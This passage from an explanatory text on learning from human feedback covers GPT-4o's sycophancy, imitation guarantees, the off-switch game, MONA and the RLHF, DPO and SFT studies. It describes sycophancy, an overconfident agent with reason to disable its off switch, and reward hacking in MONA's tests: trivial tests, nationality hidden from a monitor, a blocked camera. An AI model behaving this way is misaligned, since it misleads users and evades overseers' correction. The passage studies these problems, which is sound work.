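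A made-up example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the reward and approval for 20%, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If quality counts for 60% and approval for 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The answers and users' judgments of them are the same in both cases, but the second weighting pushes the model towards flattery during training.

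Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so it partly tested the model on what training had just encouraged. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

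The case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because OpenAI combined several changes and described its explanation as an early assessment. It also found that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys being told that a rash plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up long before the plan fails.

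### The argument that imitation is safer

One response is to train agents to copy human behaviour instead of maximising human judgements. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns a high score, so it may find actions that no person would take and no judge can assess. Imitation learning gives the agent no incentive to find such actions. If the operator never hides from a supervisor, hiding makes the arm a worse imitator, whatever reward it might bring.

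Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a formal version of this idea in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their theorem guarantees that if an event is unlikely when the demonstrator acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator does. Earlier guarantees assumed that the learner could restart the task many times, but theirs covers a learner that gets only one continuous attempt.

Their imitator starts with a set of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior probability for each. At every step, it does the following:

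1. It updates the probabilities of the models using the actions that the demonstrator has chosen so far.
2. It keeps the most probable models, according to a threshold α. A lower threshold keeps more of them.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to choose.

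Suppose two models of the operator remain. One predicts that the operator will straighten the module with probability 0.9 and press with probability 0.1. The other predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The arm takes each action with the lower of the two predicted probabilities, so it straightens the module with probability 0.6 and presses with probability 0.1. The rest of the time, with probability 0.3, it asks the operator. It asks less often as the evidence rules out wrong models.

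Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching a particular mix of tastes. Over roughly 12,000 requests, an imitator asked the agent for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

The theorem guarantees far less. With two actions, a prior of 0.1 on the correct model and the threshold α at 0.01, the bound over 100 steps is uninformative about an event unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about 10<sup>−7,400</sup>. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound scales poorly with the prior and the threshold, and they don't know whether it can be improved. The result shows that such a guarantee is possible in principle, but it gives no usable safety margin.

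A more general objection to relying on imitation is that the guarantee only protects against events the demonstrator is unlikely to cause, so it doesn't protect against the demonstrator's common mistakes. If the operator cracks one slot in 50, a perfect imitator will too.

The theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often infeasible with a real demonstrator. Without that assumption, distribution shift is still a danger for real imitators. In the HACO driving experiments, the cloned policy had no incentive to crash, but it was still unsafe.

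The last objection is that imitation limits performance. HIL-SERL did far better than the imitation methods on the memory module, and a person who needs that performance may accept some risk to get it. Imitation therefore looks most attractive when the demonstrator is already good enough and unusual behaviour would be very harmful.

### Learning the goal while acting

Another response is to have the agent pursue what the person wants while remaining unsure what that is. In an *assistance game*, the person and the agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the agent has to learn about it from what the person does during the task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

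Once ordinary IRL has finished, the agent can learn nothing more about the reward. It then does best by maximising the average of the rewards it considers possible, so any remaining uncertainty makes no difference to its behaviour. Suppose the arm assigns equal probability to the operator wanting the module in slot A and in slot B. The right slot is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and leaving the module in its tray 0. Each slot is worth 0 on average, so the arm can expect to gain nothing by moving the module.

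In an assistance game, the arm can pick up the module, which it has to do in either case, and then ask. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, this plan has a value of 0.9. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that combining learning and acting in this way has advantages over learning the reward first. The agent can wait to ask a question until the answer affects its next move. If the arm asked all its questions before starting, it would have to guess which ones would matter.

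### The off-switch game

The same uncertainty can give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action has a value U to the person, which may be negative, and being off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the value to the person but is uncertain about U.

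Suppose the arm is about to press the module down. Pressing is worth 1 if the module is straight and −2 if it is crooked, because pressing a crooked module cracks the slot. The arm estimates an 80% chance that the module is straight, so pressing at once is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 on average. If the arm waits, an operator who always decides correctly will allow the press if the module is straight and switch the arm off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 on average, twice as much as pressing at once.

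The advantage shrinks as the arm becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the operator makes mistakes. In the last column, the operator makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Arm's confidence that the module is straight | Press at once | Wait for a perfect operator | Wait for an operator who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
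| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

With a perfect operator, waiting is never worse than acting, because the operator's decision gives the arm free information. With the fallible operator, the arm does better to press at once when its confidence is above about 97%. Above that level, it also has a reason to disable its off switch if it can.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

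$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi_H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. The person's policy π<sub>H</sub> gives the probability of allowing an action worth U, so its slope measures how strongly the decision depends on the action's value. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of being corrected, and the second is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random. As the robot becomes certain, the first term disappears, but the second remains if the person makes mistakes.

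This isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about belief and human error as typically unrealistic, so it extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of error.

A robot in the off-switch game infers from being switched off that its action was probably bad, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. A safely interruptible agent, such as one using Q-learning, learns nothing about the task from being stopped and simply doesn't learn to avoid it.

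### Agents that are confidently wrong

The robot's reason to defer depends on its own confidence, which may be misplaced. Suppose the arm's camera has shifted, leaving it 99% sure that a crooked module is straight. By the calculation above, the arm should ignore the fallible operator and press, so the off switch doesn't protect the slot when the operator needs it to.

The same can happen when the arm is wrong about the operator's goals, as in misspecified IRL. If none of the rewards it considers penalizes scratching the contacts, the arm can become sure that scratching is harmless, and it will then treat an attempt to switch it off as human error. Critics call the general difficulty the *problem of fully updated deference*. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites both this problem and Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018).

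An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful to the person, and the loss is greater when the robot has many actions to choose from.

"The Off-Switch Game" notes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. The game therefore supports the claim that an agent with well-founded uncertainty will accept correction from a competent person if that person is the best source of information about what to do.

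### MONA: approval of one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep human approval as a reward but limit how far ahead reinforcement learning can plan. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps never reach earlier ones, so any long-term planning has to come through the overseer's judgement, as in TAMER. MONA does this for safety, to stop the agent from learning a plan that earns a high reward in ways the overseer doesn't understand.

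In the earlier example, an arm trained with MONA would gain nothing from moving behind the screen, because the later insertion doesn't count towards the reward for that move and the operator has no reason to approve of the move itself.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

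In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

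The third setting was a simple grid in which the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one of the two boxes and then push both into the hole for twice the reward, but the MONA agent did not. When the approval was less accurate, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but the researchers could still find a planning horizon that gave good results without cheating.

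The approval must come from the overseer's prediction, not from observing what happens. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The hidden signals returned because influencing that decision could now raise the summary's score.

MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A flattering reply to a user is a single action, so if the overseer likes flattery, MONA will reinforce it. MONA would therefore not have prevented the problem with GPT-4o. In the programming task, the model could still write code that just listed the expected answers. A designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

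MONA's main drawback is that an agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why its steps are useful. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have great difficulty learning a move like one that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and recognised only after the game that it was brilliant. Similarly, the arm's operator might never approve an unfamiliar twist that frees a jammed module, even if it worked better than anything the operator knew. MONA can still outperform imitation, because an overseer may recognise a good action without being able to carry it out. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They expected developers to be able to detect and correct most reward hacking, and saw MONA as preparation for agents whose plans people can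 no longer evaluate.

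## The three methods in the training of language models

The language models in the GPT-4o and MONA examples learn by the same methods as the robot arm, although their developers use different names for the methods. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Suppose a user asks how to install a memory module. Once the model has written "Line up the", it might give "notch" a probability of 0.7 and "module" a probability of 0.2.

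Practice is easier to arrange for a language model than for a robot arm. Each action adds a token to the text, so the developer always knows what state it will lead to. The developer can also start the model from any state by pasting in the text, which is hard to do with an arm. A bad practice answer does no damage if nobody acts on it.

Recovering from a mistake is harder for a language model because it can't take back a token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this weakens the usual argument for interactive training, that learners need to see their own mistakes to learn how to recover from them. Models that reason at length before answering can partly get around the problem by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying again.

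### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is behavioural cloning applied to text, where the demonstrations are good answers to prompts. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) follows Christiano and colleagues' method of learning a reward model from comparisons, but people compare written answers instead of clips.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three stages:

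1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. This dataset had 33,000 prompts.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trained the model from the first stage to earn a high score from the reward model. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

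The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These comparisons combine the effects of all three stages. Comparing InstructGPT with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning is a better test of what RLHF added, and there the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 73% of the time. But InstructGPT had also learned from the rankings, so it had more human data than the baseline as well as a different algorithm.

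InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tests during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text. They also say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than to human values in general.

Developers have since changed every stage. Other models now write many of the demonstrations, some methods leave out the reward model, and programs can often check answers that people once had to judge.

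### Is RLHF human input during training?

In the third stage of InstructGPT's training, a reward model scored the language model's answers, with no person judging them. The reward model had been trained on people's earlier rankings of answers from the developers' own models, so people did respond to what the learner produced. Whether RLHF counts as human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning therefore depends on when the developer collects the labels and where the labelled answers came from.

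| Arrangement | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | What people do during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels collected once, no reward model | An earlier model | People | Nothing |
| Labels collected once, with a reward model | First an earlier model, then the current one | First people, then the reward model | Nothing |
| Labels collected in rounds | The newest model at each round | People at each round, the reward model in between | Compare new answers between rounds |
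| Continuous feedback | The current model | People, usually with a reward model | Keep judging while the model trains |

Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third stages, collecting new rankings of the current best model's answers each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models with only supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models already trained by reinforcement learning, so InstructGPT falls between the second and third rows.

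Only the last two rows fit the definition of HIL-RL, which requires human input during training. Christiano and colleagues' agents belong in the last row because people kept comparing new clips while the agents trained. ChatGPT users give thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings all the time, but these influence the model only when OpenAI trains on them. If OpenAI does that in batches, the ratings belong with labels collected in rounds.

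The table also shows that fresh answers differ from fresh human labels. A reward model can score millions of new answers without any new information from people. This distinction matters for interpreting most experiments on fresh data.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the fact that in RLHF the model normally has to stay close to a reference model, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. Under that restriction, the best policy raises an answer's probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward:

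$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the policy must stay near the reference model. One can run this formula backwards. If a policy gives an answer twice the probability that the reference model did, it behaves as if that answer had a reward of β log 2, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. Putting these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the comparisons:

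$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y<sub>w</sub> is the answer that the person preferred, y<sub>l</sub> is the other one, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two installation guides the same probability. If training doubles the probability of the better guide and halves that of the worse one, the ratio between them becomes 4 to 1. The policy then predicts an 80% chance that a person prefers the better guide.

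The loss would be the same if the better guide became half as likely as before and the worse one an eighth as likely. The ratio would still be 4 to 1, but the model would write the better guide less often, and the lost probability would go to answers that nobody compared.

Developers usually run DPO on a fixed set of comparisons, which saves compute because the model generates no text during training. The same loss also works with fresh data: a developer can have the current model generate pairs of answers, get each pair judged, and train on the result. DPO therefore specifies how the algorithm uses human input but not when developers collect it.

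### Fixed data against fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared fixed and fresh data using the same loss, a close relative of DPO's. A large preference model, used in place of people, labelled an existing set of answer pairs. In the fixed version, the language model trained directly on these pairs. In the fresh version, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged new answers that the language model produced during training. Both versions therefore started from the same simulated human judgments.

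Tang and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more. Performance rose and then fell as the policies moved further away, because both versions eventually exploited errors in what they were optimising. At the same distance, fresh answers generally gave better results than fixed data, and their best performance was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers tried many settings for fixed data and only one for fresh answers.

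They then tested several others:

- Fresh answers might simply cover more ground. The researchers saved everything from a fresh run, shuffled it, and trained a new model on it as fixed data. On most datasets this helped little, although a small amount of shuffling did no harm.
- The fixed answers might be too poor. Training on pairs written by an already well-trained model worked badly, while including answers from the starting model helped.
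- The preference model might be a better judge. It was, but judging well did not predict writing well. Policies trained on fixed data correctly classified 60% to 70% of the original pairs, and those trained on fresh answers did no better than chance but wrote better answers.
- The models might be too small. The gap remained when the researchers increased the language model from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, though it narrowed on some tasks.

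Tang and colleagues concluded that it matters that the answers come from the current policy. They also observed the problem from the DPO example. The preferred answers in the dataset became less likely during training, most of all with fixed data. Fresh answers limit this problem because the loss applies to what the model is currently likely to write.

The conclusion depends partly on the loss. When the model was instead trained with ordinary supervised learning on the better answer of each pair, shuffled data from a fresh run worked about as well as the fresh run itself.

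Swamy and colleagues found the advantage of fresh answers puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the language model's new answers add none. They proved that under idealised conditions, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

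Their experiments nevertheless showed a clear gap between training on fresh and fixed data. They used DPO throughout to train models to summarise online posts. In the fresh version, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a new pair. The reward model had started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. With GPT-4o as the judge, the fresh version won more often. Training on fresh summaries could also improve a model that had already finished DPO on the fixed data. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the fresh version made almost no difference, so the benefit did not seem to come from having more examples.

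They suggest that reinforcement learning does better than direct training on comparisons because judging is simpler than writing. A person can recognise a clear installation guide without being able to write one, and a network can similarly learn a simple rule for scoring guides from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write them. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that do well under some simple rule, while direct training on comparisons searches all policies. Ng and Russell made much the same argument for inferring a reward instead of copying actions.

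If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. When the summaries were two words long, fresh answers improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. When the score counted how many words matched a reference summary in order, fresh answers gave no improvement. A model has to know the reference summary to judge by that score, and if it knows the summary, it can write it out.

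These tests support the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and all the experiments involved summarising. The explanation also doesn't obviously account for Tang and colleagues' shuffled data, which already contained a preference model's judgements of the learner's own answers but still helped little. Both the simpler judge and the order in which the answers arrive probably matter.

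Neither study tested the value of fresh human labels, because a model judged every new answer in the fresh versions. Christiano and colleagues' comparison of early and continuing labels comes closer, but a program supplied those labels too.

### Does imitation memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards in a calculation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the navigation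 task from New York to other cities.

The table shows performance on the changed tasks, with equal computation for both methods. The two rows for new directions give accuracy per step.

| Change from training to test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
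| New directions, places as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, places as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse in every row, and reinforcement learning made it better. However, the reinforcement learning runs all began with some supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning failed without it because the original model wrote long, rambling answers, and the program could not extract a result to reward. Reinforcement learning also could not repair a model that had become fixed on the training rule through too much supervised fine-tuning.

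Reinforcement learning also benefited from a checker that let the model revise its answer several times. Performance on the new card values improved by 6 percentage points with ten attempts, but by only half a point with one. The result therefore reflects more than the difference between copying and maximising a reward.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the apparent memorisation to prompts that never change. If face cards always count as 10 in the training data, the model can get every answer right without using the rule. Pomerleau's network made a similar mistake when it steered by the ditch. With varied prompts and demonstrations that include reasoning steps, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks.

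Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some earlier experiments may have stopped too soon. They trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, the models were much better at maths but no better, or even worse, at several other tasks. After eight passes, most of the other abilities had risen above their starting level. Repetition itself seemed to help. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

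The quality and form of the solutions mattered too. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Training data | Maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| NuminaMath, with lower-quality solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

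In the third row, imitating solutions to the arithmetic game improved performance in coding and science, even though the game resembles Chu and colleagues' card game. Ren and colleagues think that the model learned general habits, such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails. Weaker models trained on the same data mainly copied the length of the solutions. The study shows that supervised fine-tuning can generalise well under the right conditions, but these figures do not show whether it generalises better than reinforcement learning.

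Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, make that comparison directly and argue that earlier comparisons gave reinforcement learning more data. In their reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote eight solutions to each maths problem, while the usual supervised dataset has one. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on reasoning tasks outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8, while supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem left the score below 43.8. Fine-tuning on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions closed it, perhaps because many of them contain useful steps.

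Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions in its training data came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model. This is strong evidence that the data matter more than the rule for updating the model. But reinforcement learning was still needed to produce most of that data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on data, and tries to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that process images by filtering the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

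### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A model can also lose old abilities while it learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model on maths, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

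The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

To see why reinforcement learning changes the model less, suppose a model answers a question about memory modules with correct wording A 50% of the time, correct wording B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 40%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer raises A and B in proportion, to 83% and 17%. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is 0.51, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If the demonstrations all use wording B, supervised fine-tuning pushes B towards 100% and the divergence towards 2.30, even though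 the resulting model is no more accurate.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own answers (on-policy data) or because it penalises wrong ones. Supervised learning on only the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that penalised wrong answers but used fixed data caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from the on-policy data.

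In the small experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels were closest to the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So imitation doesn't have to cause forgetting, but demonstrations from a person or another model will seldom match what the learner would have written. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change on the new task damages old abilities, and they did not test the largest models.

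### Inverse reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation

A developer who has demonstrations but no comparisons can still train a reward model by treating each demonstrated answer as better than the language model's own answer to the same prompt. The language model then trains on this reward and writes new answers, and the process repeats. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it resembles GAIL.

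SPIN, a method by Chen and colleagues, compares demonstrations with the model's own answers but has no separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues proved that a linear variant of SPIN makes the same updates, on average, as plain supervised fine-tuning, so this variant brings no benefit. The extra term for the model's own answers averages to zero, because lowering the probability of every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

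Learning a separate reward can help more if judging text is easier than writing it. Swamy and colleagues cite several studies in which interactive training on demonstrations beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning, including 2024 work by Wulfmeier and colleagues and by Sun and van der Schaar. Exploration is also less of an obstacle for a language model than for a robot, because a pretrained model already writes mostly sensible text and needs only computing time to practice.

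In *on-policy distillation*, a smaller model writes an answer, and a larger model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The smaller model then trains to match those probabilities. This is DAgger, a form of imitation learning, with the larger model as the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the larger model writes the answers and the smaller one copies them, as in behavioural cloning.

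Suppose the smaller model's guide starts with an instruction to leave the computer plugged in. The larger model might assign a high probability to a next sentence that corrects this mistake. The smaller model would never see that correction in the larger model's own guides, because they don't contain the mistake. A person could hardly supply such labels for every token of a long answer, but a model can score the whole text in one pass. As in DAgger, the learner can learn only what the teacher can already do, including how to continue from a bad start.

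Hou and colleagues provide some indirect support for training on text close to the learner's own. With one solution per problem, data from a model derived from the learner led to better general reasoning than data from a larger, stronger model. A mixture of the two worked best, so some outside material still helped.

### Automatic checks and what people still decide

In the 2026 experiments, people supplied almost none of the feedback directly. Hou and colleagues' reinforcement learning used a program that checked the final answer to each maths problem. The model wrote eight solutions, and the algorithm scored each by how it compared with the group:

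$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of the eight are correct, each correct solution gets a score of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the correct ones become more likely. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to learn from.

Other models did most of the remaining work. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote all the solutions in Ren and colleagues' main dataset, and a program discarded those with wrong answers. GPT-4.1 judged whether the finished models gave harmful replies. Tang and colleagues had already used models in place of human judges, as had Swamy and colleagues. When a program or another model supplies all the feedback, the training is not human-in-the-loop in the narrow sense, even though it uses the same algorithms as RLHF.

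These studies don't show how much of the feedback in commercial training still comes from people. Feedback is especially easy to automate in maths, because a program can compare the final answer with a known one. A program can't check in this way whether an explanation is clear or advice is considerate, so a developer needs either people's judgements or a model that has learned to predict them. A model used as a judge may repeat the errors of the people or models it learned from.

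People also still decide what to check. A program that checks only final answers will reward a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on correct maths solutions made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. The models' reasoning sometimes included a justification for answering, for example that the request was educational. The filter for correct answers could not have caught this, and the researchers found it only because they also chose to test for safety.
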